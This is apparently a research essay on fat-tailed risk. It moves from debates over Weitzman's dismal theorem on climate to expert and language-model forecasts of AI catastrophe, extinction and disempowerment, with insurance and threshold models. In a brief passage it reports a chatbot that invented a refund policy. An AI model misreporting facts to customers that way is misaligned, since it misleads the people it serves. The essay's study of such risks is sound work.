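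Nordhaus instead looked for an upper limit on the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple regression on 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide data from an Antarctic ice core gave about 11 °C per doubling. This overstates the warming the gas causes, because warming also releases carbon dioxide. Nordhaus proposed cutting the distribution off at around 12 °C. The cutoff prevents an infinite result in his setting, but the probability of extreme warming still depends heavily on the shape of the tail below it. If everything above 12 °C is removed from Weitzman's Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding 10 °C is still about 0.6%, more than 8,000 times the figure from the normal distribution.

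Physics can narrow the range further if the forecast has a date. Weitzman's tables describe eventual warming, which may take centuries. Millner used a simple model in which warming t years after a doubling of carbon dioxide is

T(t) = S[1 − e^(−K√t / S)],

where K is a constant. However large S is, T(t) cannot exceed K√t, and doubling that limit takes four times as long. The climate scientist Gerard Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman drew the policy conclusion in an abstract on Stand Up Economist, Bauman's website. Because the ocean warms so slowly, the temperatures in the fat tail are many centuries away, and they have little effect on an analysis that assumes steady growth and puts large damages only at very high temperatures. Here knowledge of a mechanism limits the probability by a given date without any assumption about the tail of S.

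No such mechanism exists for damage to the economy, so Nordhaus studied ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a Pareto exponent of 4.2 for falls of at least 15%. In his simplified version of the theorem, expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least one more than the exponent, which here means at least 5.2. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough. But even with thousands of observations, the estimated shape depends on where the tail begins. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The required η is then about 3.4, which is below the value of 4 that Martin and Pindyck later tried.

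In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and estimated a tail index from the highest values of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An index below 1 means the average is infinite. The index was well above 2 in Nordhaus's DICE and in PAGE. In FUND, with η at 1, it was about 0.5 when the model discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year and about 3.5 at 3%.

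The results of these tests reflect the models more than the climate. PAGE draws its inputs from distributions with fixed upper limits, and Anthoff and Tol say this is why its tail thins at the far end. When they applied the test to 2,786 published estimates, they could not reject the dismal theorem.

### Infinite value, high probability and strict policy

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one, though each can be true when the others are false. The claims are that the expected benefit of preventing catastrophe is infinite, that the chance of passing some threshold is high, and that a strict policy is best.

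In an example from Nordhaus, an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with η above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 to the millionth power. This result holds without a fat tail because zero consumption has infinitely negative utility.

Nordhaus's example of building near an earthquake fault shows that rare events can matter without producing an infinity. Planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance might require buildings to stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the required distance grows but eventually levels off, the tail matters and a best policy exists. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never levels off, there is no best policy. Nordhaus called the second case strong tail dominance,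 and the dismal theorem describes one instance of it.

Pindyck refuted the claim of infinite value for anyone who accepts that marginal utility has a ceiling. Millner reached a similar conclusion after sorting the theorem's critics into three groups:

- Some said that the theorem had no bearing on cost-benefit analysis because it included no policy. Millner answered by adding one, and found that the infinity could survive.
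- Others said that the tail might not be fat. Millner agreed that a different prior or the slow response of the ocean could remove the fat tail in temperature. But if consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of reaching it, CRRA utility with η of 1 or more gives an infinite loss again.
- Others, including Pindyck, objected to the utility function. Millner found only this criticism convincing.

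Weitzman eventually abandoned most of this position. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he called the infinite result absurd and Millner's overall assessment fair, but he kept the theorem as a warning against ignoring extreme outcomes.

The ceiling changes how much an extreme outcome counts but not how likely it is, so it does not affect the claim about probability. Pindyck did not deny this. He wrote that finding the most realistic distribution was important, and that researchers should pay particular attention to extreme outcomes. Following this advice requires an estimate of the distribution, which he thought the data could not provide.

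Pindyck refuted the general claim that a fat tail calls for stricter policy, and Weitzman's figures support him. Cutting the eventual concentration from 700 to 500 ppm lowers the chance of passing 10 °C by 2.4 percentage points under the fat-tailed Pareto distribution and by 0.1 under the thin-tailed normal. But the same cut lowers the chance of passing 5 °C by 18.5 points under the Pareto and by 27 under the normal, so if 5 °C is already catastrophic, the policy is more valuable under the thin tail. A policy's value depends on how much risk it removes, and Nordhaus noted that an infinite expected loss does not show this. For example, if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

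A fat tail in temperature also matters little unless warming does severe damage, as Weitzman conceded. In DICE, 10 °C of warming reduces output by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. A 1.4% chance of losing 19% is an expected loss of about 0.3%. Weitzman did not believe the damage estimate, and cited a study of heat stress which found that, with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours' exposure to the heat could be fatal.

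His remaining argument for early action was that policymakers cannot wait to find out which tail shape is right. If emissions stopped completely after carbon dioxide had reached 800 ppm, the concentration would still be about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years. If the pollutant cleared quickly, policymakers could correct their course, and the assumed tail would matter much less.

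### Whether a cap moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere

Someone still has to choose the ceiling. Millner's smooth alternative to CRRA utility is:

U(C) = ζ(ν + C/η)^(1−η),

where ζ sets the scale and ν controls how bad very low consumption is. At ν = 0 this is CRRA utility. With η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution, the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1. Because the figure is stable above 1, Millner thought that a reasonable choice of ν could make the tail unimportant.

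That stability depends on a strong assumption about extreme poverty. With ν = 1 and η = 4, a person with no consumption values an extra unit of consumption only 2.4 times (1.25⁴) as much as a person at today's level does. With ν = 0.001, the factor is about 4 billion. Anyone who finds 2.4 too low has to use a smaller ν, which makes the answer sensitive again. Millner accepted that any value of ν needs a justification.

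The ceiling on losses also depends on how risk-averse a person is. Millner gave each person a utility of −(v + C)^(−φ), which stays finite even at zero consumption, and let risk aversion, φ, vary across the population. Total welfare can still be minus infinity, because a few extremely risk-averse people dominate the sum. If v is 0.1 and φ follows a gamma distribution with a scale of 1, this happens once consumption falls to about 27% of today's level. The result requires that risk aversion have no upper limit in the population, however rare the extreme values are, and Millner acknowledged that critics might reject this assumption.

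A ceiling on losses based on the value of lives raises ethical questions. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discussed Weitzman's idea of a "value of statistical civilization", a finite price for avoiding the loss of civilisation. That price might be the total value of all the lives involved, or more, and cost-benefit analysis is sensitive to which is chosen. Frank also reported a study in which Simon Dietz avoided the question by limiting losses to 99% of consumption. Without new climate policy, Dietz's average social cost of carbon was $445 a tonne under one set of discounting assumptions and $346 under another. Under the first set, the 5th percentile was $21 and the 95th was $1,862.

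A cap on utility therefore moves part of the arbitrary choice from the far end of the probability distribution to the value of the worst outcome. This is still an improvement, because it makes sufficiently small probabilities irrelevant. If the worst loss is 1,000 times the cost of preventing it, a chance below 1 in 1,000 cannot justify the cost. Millner cited a general theorem to this effect and concluded that a cap eliminates the tail problem entirely when choosing between policies. This conclusion is too strong, because how small a probability must be to ignore it depends on the cap.

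In Weitzman's comparison, the chance of a climate sensitivity above 10 °C is 1.4% under the Pareto distribution and 7 in 10 million under the normal. A policy that removed this risk would be worth its cost under the Pareto if the loss were more than about 71 times the cost, but under the normal only if the loss were more than about 1.4 million times the cost. If the loss is capped between those two multiples, whether the policy is worth its cost depends on which distribution is assumed. Setting the cap at a natural maximum, such as the death of everyone alive, would make it less arbitrary, but the probability would still have to be estimated.

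## Tail shape when the worst outcome is extinction

Deaths, at least, are capped, because an AI disaster cannot kill more than the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is therefore finite whatever the shape of the tail. Below the cap, the meaning of tail shape depends on whether the danger is all-or-nothing or could cause disasters of any size.

### Fat tails that end

Death tolls from epidemics and wars have fat tails, but they cannot exceed the number of people alive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied deaths in major epidemics and found a tail so fat that the average appears to be infinite. They treated this as an illusion because the death toll is capped. They converted the capped toll into a variable with no upper limit, fitted a tail to that variable, and converted the result back, which gives a finite average.

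The same method gives a higher average death toll for wars than the historical record does. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the estimate is up to almost three times the simple average of past wars, depending on which wars are included. With deaths capped at 9 billion and past deaths scaled to the present population, the estimated average for wars that kill at least 145,000 people is about 40 million deaths. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) lists similar caps for earthquakes, floods and loans.

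Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail for epidemics, even with centuries of data. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) considers a log-normal distribution, which also has a fat tail but has a finite average without any cap. One of Cirillo and Taleb's checks can take a very long time to distinguish such a distribution from one with an infinite average.

Human extinction from AI may be a simpler case. If an AI system either kills everyone or does not, the distribution has only two outcomes and no tail. It can be described by a probability and a loss, as in Weitzman's example of a life-ending catastrophe. Nobody can then estimate the probability by extending a curve from milder outcomes, so the choice of curve cannot distort it, but milder outcomes also provide no evidence about it.

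### Uncertainty about a single gamble

Suppose the probability of extinction is p, utility is U₀ if humanity survives, and utility is U₁ if it does not. Expected utility is

(1 − p)U₀ + pU₁ = U₀ − p(U₀ − U₁).

Expected utility is linear in p, so each extra percentage point lowers it by the same amount. Someone unsure of p can therefore replace the range of possible values with their average.

In Weitzman's 2009 formula, the value of reducing an extinction risk depends on the risk's average probability, not on how uncertain that probability is. Let η be 2 and λ be 100, so that utility is −1 today and a life-ending catastrophe subtracts another 100. If the risk is known to be 1%, expected utility is −2. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, expected utility is −1 or −3, which also averages −2. In both cases, society would give up 50% of its consumption to remove the risk. A policy that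 halves the risk also has the same value in both cases, because it removes half a percentage point on average.

A wide spread of opinion about the risk can still matter by changing the average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely view. In Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about the width of a bell curve made the average infinite. Uncertainty about a probability cannot do this, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

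The equivalence holds only if the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and does not give extra weight to bad cases when the probabilities are unknown (ambiguity aversion). It also requires a decision that cannot wait. If society could first find out whether the risk was 0% or 2%, it would pay nothing at 0% and 67% of consumption at 2%. The spread would then matter because it makes research valuable.

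### The same gamble every year

Linearity also fails when the same unknown risk recurs. The table compares a known annual risk of 1% with an even chance that the annual risk is permanently 0% or permanently 2%.

| Chance of surviving | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Even chance of 0% or 2% a year | 99% | 90.9% | 68% | 57% | 50% |

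Uncertainty about the annual risk improves the long-run odds because the chances of survival under the two possibilities diverge over time. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Humanity has a 13% chance of lasting a century if the risk is 2% and is certain to survive if it is zero, so the overall chance is 57%. After a century of survival, an observer should be 88% confident that the risk is zero.

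If the annual risk of catastrophe is constant and known, the chance of survival falls exponentially with time. If the risk is uncertain, the chance of survival is an average over its possible values, the same kind of averaging that Weitzman applied to climate experts' curves. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a version by Sozou, who studied why people and animals value delayed rewards less. If the risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), which falls only as a power law. With k at 1%, the chance is 50% after a century and 9% after a thousand years, while a known 1% risk would leave about 4 in 100,000 after a thousand years. The fat tail is now in the time until catastrophe, so it makes long survival more likely.

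Uncertainty about the annual risk also changes the value of a policy. Halving the risk for a century raises the chance of survival by 24 percentage points if the annual risk is certainly 1%, but by only 12 points if it is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. This difference exists only if the unknown risk stays the same from year to year. If each year's risk were independently 0% or 2%, the chance of surviving the century would be 37%, the same as with a certain 1% risk.

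Forecasters seem to expect the annual risk from AI to decline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% from 2050 to 2100. Uncertainty about a constant risk would produce such a decline, but so would a dangerous transition that society gradually learns to manage.

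### Harms of every size

AI could also cause harm on any scale between a fatal accident and extinction, and then the distribution of harm does have a tail. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to divide 100% among five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The top level, "catastrophic", starts above a million deaths or at $100 billion in losses and has no upper limit, so it includes both the death of one person in 8,000 and the death of everyone. The definitions published by MIT FutureTech also assign no level to financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion.

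Averaging severity scores on a five-point scale hides much of the tail. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance, but both have the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The average treats a step from severe to catastrophic as equal to a step from negligible to minor.

Two forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey allow a rough illustration of a continuous tail. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress. Suppose a power law connects them, so that the expected number of events with at least x deaths falls as x^(−α). If events occur independently,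 a probability p of at least one event corresponds to −ln(1 − p) expected events, so 62% becomes 0.97 and 5% becomes 0.051. Then

α = ln(0.97/0.051) / ln(830,000,000/50) ≈ 0.18.

With the 1% forecast, α is 0.27. Both exponents describe a very fat tail, in which raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes events only a third to a half less frequent. Any exponent below 1 would make expected deaths infinite if there were no cap. With the cap, every event that the curve places beyond 8.3 billion deaths is counted as killing everyone.

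| Illustration for the period to 2050 | 1% forecast (slow progress) | 5% forecast (rapid progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Chance of an event that kills everyone | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Expected deaths | 61 million | 344 million |
| Share of expected deaths from extinction | 73% | 82% |
| Share from events that kill less than a tenth of humanity | 5% | 3% |

If r is the expected number of events that kill everyone and N is the population, expected deaths are rN/(1 − α). The product rN is probability times size, and the rest of the tail adds only 21% to 38% to it. With a very fat but capped tail, expected deaths therefore depend mainly on the probability of near-total loss, the quantity Pindyck recommended. Halving the forecast for the smaller event from 62% to 31%, while keeping the catastrophe forecast at 5%, changes expected deaths by only 7%. Lowering the catastrophe forecast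 from 5% to 1% reduces them by 82%.

The shape of the tail above deaths of a tenth of humanity still matters because it determines how many catastrophes become extinctions. But an event in that range kills between 0.83 and 8.3 billion people. For a given probability of catastrophe, the shape can therefore change the expected deaths from such events by at most a factor of ten, while estimates of that probability differ by much more.

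The two forecasts do not measure quite the same thing:

- The smaller event can qualify through damage alone. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Starting the curve at 10,000 deaths instead of 50 raises the exponent to between 0.26 and 0.40.
- The 62% applies to AI progress in general, while the 1% and 5% each assume a particular pace of progress.
- The smaller harm is a single event, but the larger one is a death toll over five years, which could build up from several events.
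- Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so no individual forecaster need hold both views.

Two points are also too few to show that a power law is the right curve. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* made a similar extrapolation, using a method it called "naive". It extended a power law with an exponent of 0.5 from terrorist attacks to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one biological attack a year, it estimated a 0.0014% chance per year of an attack that deadly.

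Data on cyber incidents suggest a steeper curve. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. It measured size by the number of victims and estimated an exponent of 0.74, so incidents with at least ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times as rare. The researchers extrapolated that a $200 billion loss would occur once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A log-normal curve and a power law with a cutoff fitted the data about as well as the pure power law.

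If deaths from AI followed the cyber exponent, a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths would imply only about a 4 in a million chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The lower of the experts' two forecasts is more than 2,000 times as high. One explanation is that the experts see global catastrophe as a separate danger rather than a larger version of an ordinary accident. The distribution would then combine a steep curve for accidents and attacks with a separate probability of near-total loss, and we could learn little about that probability from data on small incidents.

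### Thresholds, frequency and insurance

If an AI system's behaviour has a threshold, a small change could cause very large losses. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system with a randomly fluctuating control variable, which might represent computing power or autonomy. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while the variable is below a critical value, but above that value the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. Perrier concludes that losses then have a Pareto-like tail, and that limiting the chance of very large losses is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

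Perrier does not support the model with data or say what the control variable would be. The model's most secure result is that the chance of a huge loss cannot exceed the chance of crossing the threshold, since no loss occurs without a crossing. The two chances are equal only if every crossing leads to a huge loss. In Perrier's working example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss grows with the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance, so its tail is fat only if the control variable's tail is fat.

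*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models how often catastrophes happen separately from how much damage they do. It adapts a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and each causes a loss with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The annual loss has mean λξ and variance λ(σ² + ξ²), so a fatter tail with the same mean loss per catastrophe makes annual losses less predictable without changing their average.

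Their main concern is that analysts will underestimate λ because many possible AI catastrophes have never happened and no one has thought of them. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and loss for each, which should also restrain exaggerated fears. The US Treasury already asks insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. An analyst who counts only a share π of the imagined risk underestimates the expected annual loss, λξ, by (1 − π)λξ. For example, if a $500 billion catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and π is a quarter, the analyst misses $7.5 billion of a $10 billion expected annual loss.

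Carpenter and colleagues assume that the mean loss is finite and that a moment-generating function exists, which rules out an uncapped power law. Their method therefore could not handle the tail in the illustration above if deaths were not capped. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also separates frequency from harm by estimating how often a scenario starts, how likely it is to run its course and how much damage it would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks, using estimates from human experts and from experts simulated by language models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such modelling as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

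Insurers have the clearest reason to care about the shape of the loss distribution, because they must be able to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected loss is $100 million. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, and a reserve modestly above the expected loss is enough. If all the companies use the same AI model and fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

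This kind of concentration already exists. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can yet measure how strongly the resulting losses would be correlated. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is no history of AI catastrophes to estimate this from, and that the only substitutes are cloud outages and similar incidents.

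Trout and colleagues also see signs that the tail is getting fatter. Trout, the lead author, works for an AI insurance company. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The risk of very large losses can therefore grow even while the incident rate falls.

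If a single loss can exceed everything else an insurer covers, selling more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to provide most of the coverage. No institution can insure against extinction, though Trout and colleagues think covering smaller related risks might help control the risk of it.

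## How far estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

Applying Pindyck's rule requires a probability of catastrophe. For AI, the available figures are opinions from surveys and forecasting studies. Since 2022, the medians in the main studies have ranged from 0.12% to 25%, a factor of about 200, but they come from different groups of respondents and refer to different events and dates.

### Expert forecasts in 2026

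The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. Its ninth wave, the May and June 2026 survey used in the previous section, also included members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

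| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both explained the increase by saying that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller disasters might prompt protective laws first.

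The institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. AI's median share of the total risk this century was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. Martin and Pindyck's method requires this kind of split because the value of averting one threat depends on the others. But experts divide the risk differently. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as large, separate risks. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the first group might count the deaths as AI risk and the second as biological risk. The total would be the same, but policymakers would get different advice about whether to spend on AI safety or vaccines.

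In September 2026, the institute also began collecting forecasts from language models. The median forecast from four leading models put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice the experts' unconditional medians. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### The main studies side by side

Few of the other studies used LEAP's definition of catastrophe, and one set no date at all.

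| Who answered | When | Event | Date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four language models | September 2026 | The same | 2100 | 12.3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% |
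| 29 AI experts in a forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 people concerned about AI | April–May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |

Individual answers vary much more than these medians. The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. The AI researchers' answers had a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of all forecasts of extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero.

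The safety leaders' 25% is the highest median in the table and needs the most careful interpretation. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and people who think the danger is serious are more likely to work on it and be invited. Their question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. It also combined extinction with the disempowerment of humanity, which could happen without mass deaths. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

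### The effect of the event and the date

In the 2022 tournament, the same people forecast two events for three dates, so these effects can be separated from differences between forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in the months before ChatGPT's release, and Rose Hadshar described the AI results in an account written with the institute. "Catastrophe" means the same as in LEAP, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

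| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio between the groups | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio between the groups | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The experts' 12% for catastrophe by 2100 is 400 times the superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction by 2050, but those figures cover different events and dates. When both groups estimate the same event by 2100, the experts' figure is about six times higher for catastrophe and eight times higher for extinction. Changing the event matters almost as much as changing the forecaster, since moving from catastrophe to extinction lowers the 2100 figure by a factor of four for the experts and nearly six for the superforecasters.

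The ratio between the groups' estimates is largest for events both thought extremely unlikely, much as Weitzman's climate curves differed most about extreme warming. But large ratios between tiny probabilities can mislead. The groups differ by a factor of 200 on extinction by 2030, which is a gap of 0.02 percentage points. They differ by a factor of six on catastrophe by 2100, but that gap is about ten points and affects expected deaths far more.

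Some of the gap comes from different expectations about AI. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. Among those who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts, so the ratio fell from nine to six. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two. Only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, and the follow-up did not define extinction precisely, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, the two groups seem to disagree about when the danger comes as well as how large it is.

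Individuals' public estimates vary in the same ways. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%. At a constant rate, Hubinger's estimate is more than 1% a year and Williams's is about 33%. The LEAP experts' 10% by 2100, which assumes rapid progress, is about 0.14% a year and is for a less extreme event. Irving's estimate can't be converted to an annual rate because he gave no date.

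### The effect of the sample and the wording

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and 12% by 2100. In 2026, the LEAP experts' unconditional forecasts were 2% and 5%. The forecasts are more likely to have fallen because different people answered than because experts became less worried, since AI became far more capable in those four years. Only 30 AI experts answered this question in the tournament, and their median depended heavily on who they were. For example, the five who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100.

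The 2023 survey had a much larger sample. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,321 of them answered the question in the table. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question they received, saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction.

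Grace's team had invited about 20,000 people, so only about 14% took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers:

- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the danger for granted. Some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis.
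- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction and did not make clear what the AI could do or when.
- Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.
- Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

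Grace replied that it was worth knowing whether researchers see an existential risk, and that she had written a detailed account of the arguments against it. The objections do not show how far off the 5% median is. If many sceptics refused to take part for Dietterich's reason, the true median is lower, but an excess of junior researchers could have skewed the result in either direction. The wording still allowed respondents to answer zero, and some did.

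Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and asked the question more than two years later, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

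Researchers can also seem much less worried if the question does not mention extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used an open question to survey more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them most, and concluded that existential risk was not their main concern. That result is compatible with a 5% median, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name a more likely harm first. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This does not show how likely they think catastrophe is either, because someone might favour a slowdown at a 1% risk or oppose one at 10%.

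Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions within five years. The figure comes from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which counted $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. LEAP's smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a closer comparison. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The two panels' estimates are therefore much closer than LEAP's 0.3% for global catastrophe by 2030 would suggest. Saeri's experts still seem more worried, since the one-in-five chance covers only one of their 24 risks and their threshold for deaths was far higher.

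Kauk put the 2023 question, with the same wording, to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because the models' training data probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the true figure is near 10%.

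### The disagreement that remains

The best evidence on why well-informed people disagree comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on an eight-week study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI, all of them experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

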